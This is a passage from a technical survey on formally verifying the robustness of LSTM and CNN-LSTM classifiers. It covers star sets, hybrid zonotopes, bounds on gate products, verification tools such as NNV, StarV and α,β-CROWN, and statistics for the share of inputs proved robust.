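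A hybrid zonotope can replace a long list of stars with a single set that has both continuous and binary variables. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the size of the exact description grows only in proportion to the number of ReLUs whose input may change sign. Each binary variable can still double the number of pieces to check later. The method can cap this number by replacing some ReLUs with triangles, but replacing all of them tends to make the sets too large.

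#### A disagreement with RnnVerify

RnnVerify, the invariant-based tool from the previous section, had reported the small network as robust for all 25 inputs at every length from 2 to 20. Tran and colleagues used exact stars and found counterexamples for 12 of these inputs at length 20. When they raised the perturbation radius from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still reported every input as robust.

RnnVerify and the star method may disagree partly because they check different properties. RnnVerify considers only the runner-up speaker, while the star method considers every speaker. In one of the counterexamples, the network's output changes from speaker 1 to speaker 10, who may not have been the runner-up. But this difference seems unlikely to explain why RnnVerify's results stayed the same with a hundred times as much noise. RnnVerify's proof counts are therefore a doubtful baseline until someone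 reproduces them independently.

#### The approximate method

The approximate version uses triangles and needs a range for every ReLU input. A relaxation factor sets how many of these ranges come from quick estimates. At 0, the verifier solves linear programs for all of them, and at 1 it solves none. In between, it saves the linear programs for the neurons whose triangles are largest, because those cause the most error. (The printed algorithm reverses the factor and solves linear programs for a larger share of neurons as it rises.)

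The table shows how many of 25 inputs each method proved robust at 20 steps, with noise of up to 0.01 on every value.

| Memory units per recurrent layer | RnnVerify | Stars, factor 0 | Stars, factor 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| 4 and 2 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 21 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 | 17 | 9 |

Star sets did much better on most of the larger networks. Of all 2,850 queries, which covered 2 to 20 steps, the star-set method proved 2,463 with a factor of 0 and 1,978 with a factor of 1. Tran and colleagues report that RnnVerify proved 2,191, although the RnnVerify paper gives 1,919 for a benchmark of the same size.

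The abstract of the 2023 paper gives a speed-up of 100 to 5,000 times from approximation, but this doesn't hold for every network. On a network with four memory units, stars at a factor of 0 took 0.13 seconds at 20 steps, compared with 151 seconds for RnnVerify. On a network with two layers of four units, the stars took 509 seconds and RnnVerify took 2.6 seconds.

NNV's *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the same kind of network, warns that approximation errors build up and may leave more sequences undecided at 20 steps. It also describes how to verify sequences of varying length by taking the union of the reachable sets for every length in a given range.

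### The product of two stars

To handle an LSTM's gates, a star method also needs products. Pal and Johnson recognise that the Hadamard product of two stars must be another star. For stars with centres c₁ and c₂, basis matrices V₁ and V₂, and predicates P₁ and P₂, they define the product as the star with

- centre c₁ ⊙ c₂,
- a block-diagonal basis, with V₁ and V₂ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and
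- a block-diagonal predicate, built from P₁ and P₂ in the same way.

This definition is wrong, for several reasons.

The formula adds vectors of different dimensions. If x₁ and x₂ have n entries each, the centre also has n, but every column of the block-diagonal basis has 2n. Stacking c₁ on top of c₂ to form the centre would fix the mismatch, but the star would then describe the pairs (x₁, x₂) before any multiplication.

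Expanding the product shows what is missing. With weights α for the first star and β for the second,

(c₁ + V₁α) ⊙ (c₂ + V₂β) = c₁ ⊙ c₂ + c₂ ⊙ (V₁α) + c₁ ⊙ (V₂β) + (V₁α) ⊙ (V₂β).

The two middle terms are linear, but each basis has to be scaled by the other star's centre, which the definition doesn't do. The last term multiplies entries of α by entries of β, and a star cannot represent such products. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) derives the same four terms for polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of weights and can therefore represent the last term exactly. However, if the two sets have h₁ and h₂ generators (the equivalent of basis vectors), their product has up to h₁ + h₂ + h₁h₂.

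No other choice of centre, basis and linear constraints could make the definition work in general. Let S be the segment of points (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1. The product of S with itself contains every point

(ts, (1 − t)(1 − s)), with t and s between 0 and 1.

Setting t = s = 1 gives (1, 0), and t = s = 0 gives (0, 1). Their midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). Reaching it would require ts = 0.5 and t + s = 1, but two numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25. The midpoint is therefore not in the set, which means the set isn't convex and can't be a star. The smallest convex set containing it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has three times the area of the original set.

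A single entry doesn't have this problem, since the product of two intervals is an interval. But carelessly computed bounds can still leave out values the product can take. Suppose a forget gate is f = 0.7 + 0.1α and the old cell state is c = 3 + 0.2β, with α and β both between −1 and 1.

| How the verifier bounds f·c | Range | Sound? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True range | 1.68 to 2.56 | |
| Product of the centres, bases unchanged | 1.80 to 2.40 | No |
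| Bases scaled, cross term dropped | 1.66 to 2.54 | No |
| Bases scaled, cross term replaced by a new weight between −0.02 and 0.02 | 1.64 to 2.58 | Yes |
| Four planes | 1.68 to 2.56 | Yes |

The four planes in the last row come from a standard argument. Since f lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and c between 2.8 and 3.2, the product (f − 0.6)(c − 2.8) can't be negative. Writing p for f·c and multiplying out,

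p ≥ 0.6c + 2.8f − 1.68.

The other three combinations of limits give

p ≥ 0.8c + 3.2f − 2.56,
p ≤ 0.8c + 2.8f − 2.24 and
p ≤ 0.6c + 3.2f − 1.92.

The verifier adds p to the star as a new weight with these four constraints. f and c are already expressed in the star's other weights, so the constraints also preserve how the product varies with the input. They are the tightest possible linear constraints on f, c and p over this rectangle.

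The enclosure is sound if the ranges for f and c are sound and the planes hold at every point of the rectangle. An interval is the simplest choice that meets these conditions, and Xie and Alanwar use one for each entry of the LSTM's hidden state. This keeps the bounds on every entry between −1 and 1 for sequences of any length.

#### What NNV computes

NNV's code can't implement the printed formula literally, because the formula adds vectors of different lengths. The documentation doesn't explain what the code does instead. NNV's *Set Types* lists affine maps, Minkowski sums and intersections among the operations on stars, but no Hadamard product, and *Layer Types* lists an LSTM layer without explaining how NNV bounds the gate products. It is therefore unclear whether the implementation uses a sound enclosure that the paper doesn't describe.

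Pal and Johnson's percentages of audio sequences proved robust depend on how the LSTM layer computes its reachable set. Their code is public, and anyone who wants to rely on those figures should first read that part of it. The layer is also easy to test by running it on a small input star, sampling many inputs from that star, and checking whether the output star contains every sampled output. If even one output falls outside by more than rounding error, the implementation is unsound. If all of them lie inside, it may still be unsound, for the same reason that a failed attack doesn't prove robustness.

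#### Sets with dents

*Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks* (Glunt, Siefert and colleagues, 2025) uses hybrid zonotopes, which can be nonconvex. A hybrid zonotope with n_b binary variables is a union of up to 2^(n_b) convex pieces, so it can approximate a nonconvex set more closely than one star can. The method breaks the LSTM's equations into functions of one or two variables and encloses each function separately.

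They also show why a verifier shouldn't bound the same quantity twice. To enclose sin(x) + sin(x)², a naive decomposition computes sin(x) once for each term, so the two copies have separate error margins and can take different values for the same x. Their algorithm detects the repetition and keeps a single copy, which makes the enclosure both smaller and tighter. A verifier for LSTMs must likewise avoid duplicating the hidden state, because all four gates use it.

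### StarV and SparseStar

Stars for LSTMs grow quickly. If a verifier encloses every function separately, each unit needs eight new weights per step, five for the sigmoids and tanhs and three for the products. With 32 units and 14 frames, that makes 3,584 new weights. Each one adds a column and several rows to the constraint matrix.

*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) addresses this with a representation called SparseStar and a different way of enclosing the gates. It bounds each combined operation, such as σ(x)·tanh(y), directly in three dimensions, much as POPQORN and Prover do. This requires only one new weight per product, so the same LSTM would need at most 1,344 new weights.

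A star can also use several planes for the same product. The section on gates compared three pairs of planes for σ(x)·tanh(y) with x and y between −1 and 1, and no pair was best in both tests. A star that includes all three pairs guarantees a lower bound of −0.249 when y equals x, and −0.196 when a later layer subtracts 0.4y. These are the best values from each test, and getting them doesn't require knowing in advance which planes will help. The extra planes add constraints to the linear program that the verifier has to solve. Tran and colleagues describe their enclosure in a single sentence, without saying how many planes it uses.

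#### Sparse storage and predicate reduction

SparseStar removes dependent basis vectors and stores only the nonzero entries of the constraint matrix. Most entries are zero because each product depends directly on only a few of the weights. For example, if an MNIST image is divided into 14 frames of 56 pixels and the LSTM has 32 units, the full star has up to 784 weights for the pixels and 1,344 for the products. A constraint on one product involves at most 91 of these 2,128 weights: 56 for the current frame, 32 for the previous hidden state, two for the cell state and one for the product itself. More than 95% of the matrix is therefore zero.

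Unlike compression, predicate reduction changes the set. It removes weights according to their depth, which reflects how far back in the calculation they were added to the star. The setting DR controls how far back the remaining weights go.

This can lose the relationship between weights. Suppose α₂ and α₃ both stay within 0.01 of an older weight α₁, which lies between −1 and 1. The difference α₂ − α₃ can't exceed 0.02. If the verifier drops α₁ and keeps only the ranges of α₂ and α₃, its bound on the difference grows to 2.02. The larger set is still sound, but a proof that relied on the difference being small will fail.

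As in the earlier star methods, users can compute the ranges with linear programs or estimate them quickly. StarV calls these settings LP and EST.

StarV also has methods that compute the probability of a violation when the inputs follow a truncated Gaussian distribution. These methods work only for piecewise-linear activations, so they don't apply to LSTMs.

#### The MNIST test

Tran and colleagues tested SparseStar on an LSTM and a GRU, called L15 and G15, that classify MNIST digits. The test covers two time steps, and each value in each frame may change by up to ε. They compared several SparseStar settings with POPQORN and with auto_LiRPA, a general library that computes linear bounds for networks built from standard operations.

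| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| SparseStar with LP | Proves the most inputs robust on both networks |
| auto_LiRPA | Matches LP at small ε and falls behind as ε grows |
| SparseStar with EST | Overtakes auto_LiRPA on the LSTM at ε = 0.025 |
| SparseStar with EST and DR = 1 | Proves the fewest inputs of the SparseStar settings |
| POPQORN | The most conservative method overall |

The change in order fits the way the bounds work. With a small ε, each gate's input has a narrow range, the surfaces are almost flat, and one plane on each side is nearly as good as several. As the ranges widen, the choice of planes and the relations between weights matter more. EST's lead over auto_LiRPA at ε = 0.025 suggests that SparseStar's advantage comes partly from its enclosure of the products, as well as from solving a linear program for every range.

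The two-step test shows little about longer sequences. If the initial cell state is zero, as is usual, the forget gate multiplies an uncertain memory only once in two steps, so errors in the cell state barely accumulate. Predicate reduction should also be most useful for long sequences, where the star would otherwise become very large. A two-step test therefore shows which proofs the reduction loses, but little about the computation it could save.

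## Adding convolutional layers and choosing a tool

In a CNN-LSTM, the input passes through the convolutional layers before it reaches the LSTM. A verifier must therefore compute the set of feature sequences those layers can produce and use it as the LSTM's input. Convolution, average pooling and batch normalisation add no error to a star or a linear bound, but ReLU and max pooling can add error before the LSTM's first gate.

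### Layers that add no error

Each output of a convolutional layer, before its activation function, is a weighted sum of nearby inputs plus a constant. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2025) flatten the input and output into vectors and write the layer as a single matrix. Most of the matrix's entries are zero because each output depends on only a few inputs.

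A convolutional layer is an affine map, so a star passes through it exactly. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) use stars whose centre and basis vectors are images. They apply the filter to the centre and to each basis image, adding the bias only to the centre. Pal and colleagues give the same rule for one-dimensional filters that slide along a time series. Back-substitution is also exact here, since it only multiplies the coefficients by the layer's matrix.

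Average pooling is a filter with equal weights, so the same rule covers it. The rule also covers batch normalisation once training has finished, because the layer then subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation from the current input, so the verifier has to bound a division by an uncertain number.

### How one changed step becomes three

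Take a sequence of five steps with one feature, x = (1, 3, 2, 0, 1), and a filter of length 3:

yₜ = 0.5xₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.5xₜ₊₁,

with zeros beyond both ends. Only the third input may change, by an amount δ between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Time step | Input | Filter output | Range of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | Fixed |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 − 0.5δ | 2.25 to 2.75 |
| 3 | 2 + δ | 3.5 + δ | 3 to 4 |
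| 4 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5δ | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Fixed |

The specification allows a change at one step, but the LSTM receives changed values at three steps, starting one step before it. A second convolutional layer with filters of length 3 would spread the change to five steps. Some networks use causal filters, which combine only the current and earlier steps, so a change at the last step affects only the last output.

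All three outputs still depend only on δ, so a star represents them with one weight. Its basis vector changes from (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, −0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). A verifier that keeps only the range of each output loses this relation. The sum of the outputs is 6.5 + δ, which lies between 6 and 7, but adding the separate ranges gives 5.5 to 7.5.

The filter can also enlarge the perturbation. If every input may change by up to ε, an output may change by up to (0.5 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 2ε, so a certificate for a CNN-LSTM at radius ε is not comparable with one for an LSTM whose features were perturbed directly by ε.

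Knowing how filters spread a change also helps check published results. Pal and colleagues perturbed every feature of a battery's sensor readings, either at the last of 30 steps or at all of them, and measured how much of the network's output range fell within the allowed tolerance. The average was 73.87% at 2.5% noise and 35.95% at 5%, whichever steps they perturbed. If the filters had combined neighbouring steps, perturbing the earlier ones should have widened the output range. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last step has the most influence. The identical averages are evidence for a stronger claim, that the output they checked depended on the last step alone. Perturbing all the steps at 2.5% noise took 59 seconds per sequence, compared with 0.8 seconds for the last step.

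### ReLU and max pooling

A convolutional layer usually applies a ReLU to its outputs. In the five-step example, the first output is always negative and becomes 0, and the others are always positive and don't change. The ReLU is therefore linear over the whole perturbation set, and the features are still exact.

With a radius of 2, the fourth output ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. The verifier can split the star at zero or use the triangle relaxation, which for this output is

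γ ≥ 0, γ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5δ and γ ≤ 0.75 + 0.375δ.

At δ = −1 the true value is 0, but the triangle allows values up to 0.375. This is the first error in the calculation, and it appears only because the radius is large enough for an output to change sign.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. If the same entry is always the largest, the verifier copies it. Suppose instead that a window covers steps 2 and 3 and the radius is 1. The larger value is at step 3 when δ is above −2/3 and at step 2 when δ is below it, so an exact method splits the star at δ = −2/3. Each ambiguous window can multiply the number of stars.

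To avoid splitting, Tran and colleagues add a new weight for the maximum. This weight must be at least as large as every candidate and no larger than the highest value any candidate can reach, which is 4.5 here. The upper limit is loose because it doesn't depend on δ. At δ = −1, the true maximum is only 3.

A tighter limit comes from rewriting the maximum of two values as a ReLU:

max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b).

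With a = 2.5 − 0.5δ and b = 3.5 + δ, the triangle for this ReLU gives an upper bound of 3.75 + 0.75δ, which equals the true maximum at both ends of the range. A window with p values needs p − 1 of these ReLUs.

Before relaxing a ReLU or max-pooling layer, the verifier must determine which ReLU inputs can change sign and which entries in each pooling window can be the largest. Finding the exact range of every value in a 224 × 224 × 32 layer would take about ten hours if each linear program took 0.01 seconds. The ImageStar method first estimates the ranges quickly and solves linear programs only where those estimates are inconclusive. ReLU and max pooling still took most of the time when the method analysed VGG19, a large image classifier, while the convolutions took very little. If the architecture can still be changed, using average pooling instead of max pooling can make verification easier.

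The choice of relaxation can matter a lot even in a small convolutional network. Tran and colleagues tested three methods on images of handwritten digits, letting about 25 bright pixels per image take any value close to black. For their medium-sized network and largest perturbation, stars proved 88 of 100 images robust, DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds, proved 38, and zonotopes proved none. All three ran inside NNV, so the results compare reimplemented methods, not the original tools.

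### Passing the features to the LSTM

After the last convolutional layer, the verifier has one star for the whole feature sequence. It divides the centre and basis vectors by time step, which gives the LSTM the features

cₜ + Vₜα

at step t. The weights α and their constraints are the same at every step.

After a convolution over time, neighbouring frames share noise, so the Minkowski sum that is exact for simple recurrent networks would lose precision. In the five-step example, it would give a range of 5.5 to 7.5 instead of 6 to 7. A verifier for a CNN-LSTM should therefore add the matching basis vectors.

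With linear bounds, back-substitution has to continue through the convolution to the original input. Suppose the LSTM's lower bound has coefficients a₂, a₃ and a₄ on the three changed features. Substituting the filter gives x₃ a single coefficient, so the perturbation lowers the bound by at most

ε·|−0.5a₂ + a₃ + 0.5a₄|.

If the verifier stopped at the features and used their separate ranges, it would have to subtract

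ε·(0.5|a₂| + |a₃| + 0.5|a₄|),

which is never smaller. With all three coefficients equal to 1, the loss doubles from ε to 2ε.

If no ReLU or max-pooling window is ambiguous over the perturbation set, the whole front end reduces to multiplying by one matrix and adding one constant vector. A verifier built only for LSTMs could then treat it as an extra linear layer.

### CNN-LSTMs for audio and video

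Pal and Johnson verified a CNN-LSTM trained on the Japanese vowel recordings. The network assigns each recording to one of nine classes, which are almost certainly the speakers, since the recordings come from nine men pronouncing the same two vowels. Pal and Johnson call the classes vowels, but Japanese has only five.

They adapted the network from a MathWorks example that classifies sequences with one-dimensional convolutions. The CNN-LSTM classified 96.49% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 93.51% for their plain LSTM. They don't give the filter lengths or the number of filters, so readers can't calculate how far a change at one step spreads. The proofs also depend on how NNV handles the products in the LSTM, which is uncertain for the reasons in the discussion of star sets.

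In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2020) studied a much larger network for video. It applies the image classifier VGG16 to each frame and passes the resulting features to an LSTM. They tested it on UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions. Because VGG16 processes each frame separately, a change to one frame affects only that frame's features.

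Wu and Kwiatkowska perturb a video clip's optical flow, which describes how each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. They look for the maximum safe radius, the distance from the clip's flow to the nearest flow that changes the prediction. Their method divides the space of possible flows into a grid and searches the grid points, instead of enclosing the gates with planes or stars.

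The search is a game between two cooperating players. One picks a flow, and the other picks which of its dimensions to change. A gradient-based search finds flows that change the prediction, and each such flow gives an upper limit on the safe radius. A second search, based on the A* algorithm, gradually raises a lower limit. The user can stop at any time and keep the best limits so far. In the experiments, the two limits were still far apart.

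A finite grid can support a guarantee only if the network can't change too quickly between grid points, so Wu and Kwiatkowska assume that it is Lipschitz continuous. With grid spacing τ in d dimensions, every point lies within τ√d/2 of a grid point in the L2 norm. If the margin between two classes has Lipschitz constant L, a grid point guarantees its surroundings when its margin is greater than

L·τ·√d/2.

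VGG16 takes frames of 224 × 224 pixels, so a flow with two values per pixel has 100,352 dimensions. If all of them can vary, the margin has to exceed about 158·L·τ. An estimate of L from sampled inputs isn't enough for a guarantee, because it can be too low.

A radius in optical flow also can't be converted into a radius in pixel values. Shifting a plain wall by one pixel changes almost nothing, while shifting a striped shirt by the same amount can turn black pixels white. Wu and Kwiatkowska's results therefore can't be compared directly with those for pixel noise.

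### Newer work without a recurrent layer

More recent work on video verification uses networks that treat time as a third dimension of the convolution. These networks have no recurrent layer, so the results don't show how errors grow in an LSTM.

In *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks*, Tumlin and colleagues verified a classifier for four-frame videos made from handwritten digits, using a star set whose basis vectors are whole videos. Every pixel in every frame could change independently by up to one, two or three grey levels. At each limit, the method proved 7 of 10 videos robust, taking about 36 seconds per video, and left the other three undecided. With only ten videos tested, the share of such videos that the method would prove robust could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

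Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, also study networks with three-dimensional convolutions. They object to the usual pixel norms because these let an attacker add unrelated noise to every frame, whereas real perturbations tend to be correlated in space and time. Stars can represent some correlated changes with very few weights. Brightening the whole video by one unknown amount takes only one, while independent noise takes one per pixel per frame. The same specification would suit a CNN-LSTM, though a proof for uniform brightening wouldn't cover independent noise.

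The battery and turbine networks that Pal and colleagues verified have no recurrent layer either.

### What a large front end costs

StarV's results on VGG16 give a rough idea of the computing resources needed to verify the layers before the LSTM in a video classifier. Tran and colleagues verified the classification of one image of corn while letting between 200 and 3,000 "pixels" change. With 200, the final star has only 358 weights. Since 200 full-colour pixels would need 600 weights at the input, each "pixel" appears to be a single colour value.

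The table gives times in minutes. Each case had a limit of 12 hours on a computer with about 126 GB of memory. StarV ran on the original network, while α,β-CROWN and nnenum, which is also star-based, ran on a version with ReLUs in place of max pooling.

| Values that may change | StarV | nnenum | α,β-CROWN | Weights in StarV's final star |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 11 | 12 | Timed out | 358 |
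| 400 | 18 | 23 | Timed out | 642 |
| 1,000 | 42 | Timed out | Timed out | 1,613 |
| 3,000 | 128 | Out of memory | Timed out | 4,871 |

NNV ran out of memory in all four cases. StarV needs less memory because it uses sparse storage, which keeps only the nonzero values in each basis image. VGG16's first layer has 64 filters of size 3 × 3, so each basis image grows to 224 × 224 × 64 values, or about 26 MB at eight bytes per value. Changing one input value affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of those 3.2 million values, and the rest are zero. In a separate test with 20 changed pixels, StarV needed up to 38.91 MB and NNV needed 0.59 GB, a factor of about 15, although the paper reports 18.

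The proofs cover a very small set of perturbations. A VGG16 image has 150,528 colour values, and the largest case perturbs only 2% of them. The radius is 0.001/255, which is a thousandth of one grey level if values run from 0 to 1. Image files normally store whole grey levels, so the original is the only ordinary image file in the perturbation set. In the largest case, StarV took about 2.6 seconds per perturbed value. At that rate, verifying perturbations of the whole image would take more than four days.

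Suppose VGG16 processes 16 frames for an LSTM, and 3,000 values may change in each frame. VGG16 alone would take about 34 hours if it processed the frames one after another. The LSTM would then receive a star with nearly 78,000 weights and add more at every step. Verification takes far less computation when only one frame is perturbed, because the other 15 produce fixed features and VGG16 needs only one set-based calculation.

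The number of free values in the perturbation set matters as much as the size of the network. In the ImageStar paper, Tran and colleagues verified VGG16 in about a minute per case, but each perturbation set was a short line segment between an image and an adversarial version of it, so it had only one free value. Sets this small also made exact analysis possible. For VGG19, the exact method found a misclassified image near the adversarial end of the segment in a case where the approximate method returned "unknown".

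### Choosing a tool

A tool for CNN-LSTMs needs to support both convolutional and LSTM layers and keep the relations between them. StarV and α,β-CROWN have handled each kind of layer in separate tests, but those tests don't show that the tools can pass a star or a linear bound from one kind to the other. Before any long run, it is worth doing a short test on a small CNN-LSTM and checking the output bounds against sampled inputs.

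Pal and Johnson used NNV for their CNN-LSTM, and the doubts about how it handles gate products also apply to any new use. Tumlin and colleagues include recurrent networks in their feature list but don't name LSTMs there.

The *verifyNetworkRobustness* function in MathWorks' AI Verification Library returns "verified", "violated" or "unproven", so it distinguishes failed proofs from counterexamples. It offers CROWN and α-CROWN for networks built in MATLAB. Since release R2026a, it can also run α,β-CROWN on PyTorch models and on models in ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks. The documentation lists input layers for images and feature vectors, and two-dimensional convolutions, so a user may have to rewrite a one-dimensional filter as a two-dimensional filter of height 1.

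MathWorks describes β-CROWN as complete only for networks whose nonlinear functions are all piecewise linear, which excludes LSTMs.

Tumlin and colleagues compared NNV with the MathWorks library on networks without recurrent layers. They tested one safety property on 20 aircraft-collision networks. NNV proved the property for 10 of them using approximate stars, while the library proved it for none using interval bounds. On a small residual network for digits, both tools proved robustness for all 25 images at every radius. The comparison used release R2025b, which predates the α,β-CROWN option, so the aircraft-collision result may not apply to the current version.

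For an LSTM with a convolutional front end, α,β-CROWN is a sensible first choice because it supports both layer types and is actively developed. StarV is worth trying when only a few input values can change. Prover and DeepPrism may give tighter bounds on the gates, but they are easiest to use when the network has no front end or one that reduces to a single matrix.

In the table, "unconfirmed" marks a feature to check in the tool's code before choosing that tool. For POPQORN, Prover and DeepPrism, the last column gives the year of the paper, because their code may have changed since then.

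| Tool | LSTM | Convolution | Model import | Guarantee for LSTMs | Latest version or paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NNV | Layer listed, product bounds need checking | Yes | MATLAB, ONNX | Incomplete, and sound only if the product bounds are | v3.0 (2026) |
| StarV | Yes | Yes | PyTorch, ONNX | Sound, incomplete | 2025 |
| auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN | Yes | Yes | PyTorch, ONNX | Sound up to rounding, incomplete | 2026 competition entry |
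| Prover | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Sound up to rounding, incomplete | 2021 |
| DeepPrism | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Sound after the offset step, incomplete | 2026 |
| POPQORN | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Sound, incomplete | 2019 |
| MathWorks' library | Unconfirmed, most likely through α,β-CROWN | Yes, two-dimensional | MATLAB, PyTorch, ONNX | As for α,β-CROWN, if the model runs | R2026a |

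## Measuring the share of inputs proved robust as the perturbation grows

A proof of local robustness covers one input at one radius. To describe a whole network, researchers repeat the proof for many test inputs and report how often it succeeds, usually at several radii. Pal and Johnson call the result percentage robustness, or PR:

PR = 100 × (number of inputs proved robust) / (number of inputs tested).

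Increasing the radius enlarges every input's perturbation set, so the true share of robust inputs can only fall or stay the same. The share proved robust (PR) normally falls too, partly because the verifier's bounds get looser. A PR curve therefore depends on both the network and the verifier.

### Proved, robust, and not yet broken

Suppose a verifier proves 60 of 100 recordings robust, an attack finds counterexamples for 25, and neither settles the other 15. Then at least 60 recordings are robust and at most 75 are. In general,

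share proved ≤ share truly robust ≤ share that survives the attack.

The first inequality holds if the verifier is sound, and the second holds if the counterexamples are real. The gap between the lower and upper figures is the share of inputs that remain undecided. A better verifier raises the lower figure and a better attack reduces the upper one, without any change to the network.

Running both tools can also reveal errors. If an input has both a proof and a valid counterexample, either the verifier is unsound or the two tools used different perturbation sets.

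When loose bounds prevent a verifier from proving that a sample is robust, the verifier has proved nothing about that sample. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) incorrectly states that loose bounds cause many robust samples to be "incorrectly proven to be non-robust".

### Why a percentage is not a guarantee

PR estimates how often the verifier would succeed on new recordings, provided they resemble the test recordings. A different microphone or a new group of speakers could change the figure. Pal and Johnson suggest PR as an indicator of global robustness and use that term in the captions of their results, but a PR of 97% doesn't guarantee anything about a recording outside the test set.

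The estimate is even less useful against an attacker who can choose which recording to alter. A PR of 97% doesn't mean that attacks succeed at most 3% of the time, because the attacker will look for a recording among the other 3%. Someone who needs a guarantee for a new recording has to run the verifier on that recording.

### Which inputs to count

Published percentages use different denominators. Ryou and colleagues take the first 100 inputs that the network classifies correctly. Lin and Hong take the first 50 inputs, correctly classified or not, and test whether the prediction can change. Certified accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues call certified robust accuracy, is the share of all inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

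These conventions can give quite different figures for the same results. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 recordings correctly. The verifier proves that the prediction can't change for 60 of those 80, and for 10 of the 20 that the network gets wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PR among correctly classified inputs | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Predictions proved stable, right or wrong | 70 of 100 | 70% |
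| Certified accuracy | 60 of 100 | 60% |

Certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified inputs that are proved robust. For example, Ryou and colleagues trained an LSTM that recognised 83.6% of spoken digits, and the basic version of Prover certified 86% of the correctly classified recordings they tested at −90 dB. The network's certified accuracy at that noise level is therefore about 72%.

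The distinction between PR and certified accuracy matters most when comparing networks. A network that gives the same answer to every input has a PR of 100% at every radius, but its certified accuracy is only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a network to be easier to certify often lowers its ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy reflects both effects.

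### The largest proved radius for each input

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, argue that the percentage of inputs proved robust at one fixed radius leaves out too much. Someone has to choose the radius in advance, possibly without knowing what level of noise is acceptable. The percentage also doesn't show how much noise each input can tolerate, and two networks with similar percentages may differ greatly at a slightly larger radius.

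Some studies instead look for each input's critical ε, the largest radius at which the prediction provably stays correct, and examine how these values are distributed. Finding it exactly requires a complete verifier, which doesn't exist for LSTMs. The best available substitute is the largest radius at which a sound verifier can prove robustness.

The PR curve can be computed from a list of each input's largest proved radius, because PR at radius ε is the share of inputs whose largest proved radius is at least ε. The curve crosses 50% at the median of these radii. The curve doesn't identify which inputs are fragile.

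To find the largest provable radius for each input, Lin and Hong raised ε from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until the proof first failed, which can take up to 96 runs. A binary search reaches the same precision in about seven. Both methods assume that a verifier that fails at one radius also fails at every larger one. This may not hold for a tool that chooses its planes from random samples, so the search may miss a larger radius that the tool could have proved, but the proof at the radius it returns is still valid.

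Bosman and colleagues measured these distributions for 12 feed-forward networks that classify MNIST digits. For 11 of them, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. They found no significant difference between training and test images. They did not test recurrent networks, so it would be unwise to estimate an LSTM's full distribution by fitting a log-normal curve to a few results.

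Reducing the curve to one number can be convenient. In *testRNN*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) generated 2,000 altered digits for an LSTM, plotted the number misclassified against the allowed radius, and suggested comparing networks by the area under this curve. Their count depends on how the program generates its test cases, so it is evidence from testing rather than proof.

With proofs, the area has a clear meaning. If PR is written as a fraction, the area under its curve from 0 to some maximum radius is the average proved radius, with anything above the maximum counted as the maximum. Take four inputs with proved radii of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and stop the curve at 5. The area is

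1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.75,

which is also the average of 1, 2, 3 and 5. An average still hides variation. If every input has a radius of 0.01, the average is the same as when half the inputs have a radius of 0.02 and the others have none.

### Sampling error

A PR of 50% based on 100 inputs is a rough estimate. If the inputs are a random sample, an approximate 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n inputs is

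p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 50 proofs out of 100, this gives 50% ± 10 percentage points.

| Inputs tested | Margin of error when PR is 50% |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 346 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

This is uncertainty about other inputs from the same source. The proofs themselves are certain if the verifier is sound.

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If the verifier proves all 100 sampled inputs robust, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. But a verifier that can prove only 97% of all such inputs robust would prove every input in a random sample of 100 about one time in twenty.

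Most studies don't sample at random. Lin and Hong acknowledge that their first 50 samples may not represent the whole test set and that larger samples with confidence intervals would be better. Inputs can also be related to each other. Ryou and colleagues used spoken digits from only six speakers, so 100 recordings provide less information about a new speaker than the formula implies.

When two verifiers run on the same inputs, comparing their separate margins of error is too pessimistic about detecting a difference between them. It is better to compare the number of inputs that only the first verifier proved robust with the number that only the second did. If verifier A proves 70 of 100 inputs robust and verifier B proves the same 70 and two more, B does better on this sample, but two inputs are too few to show that it would also do better on another.

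### The audio study

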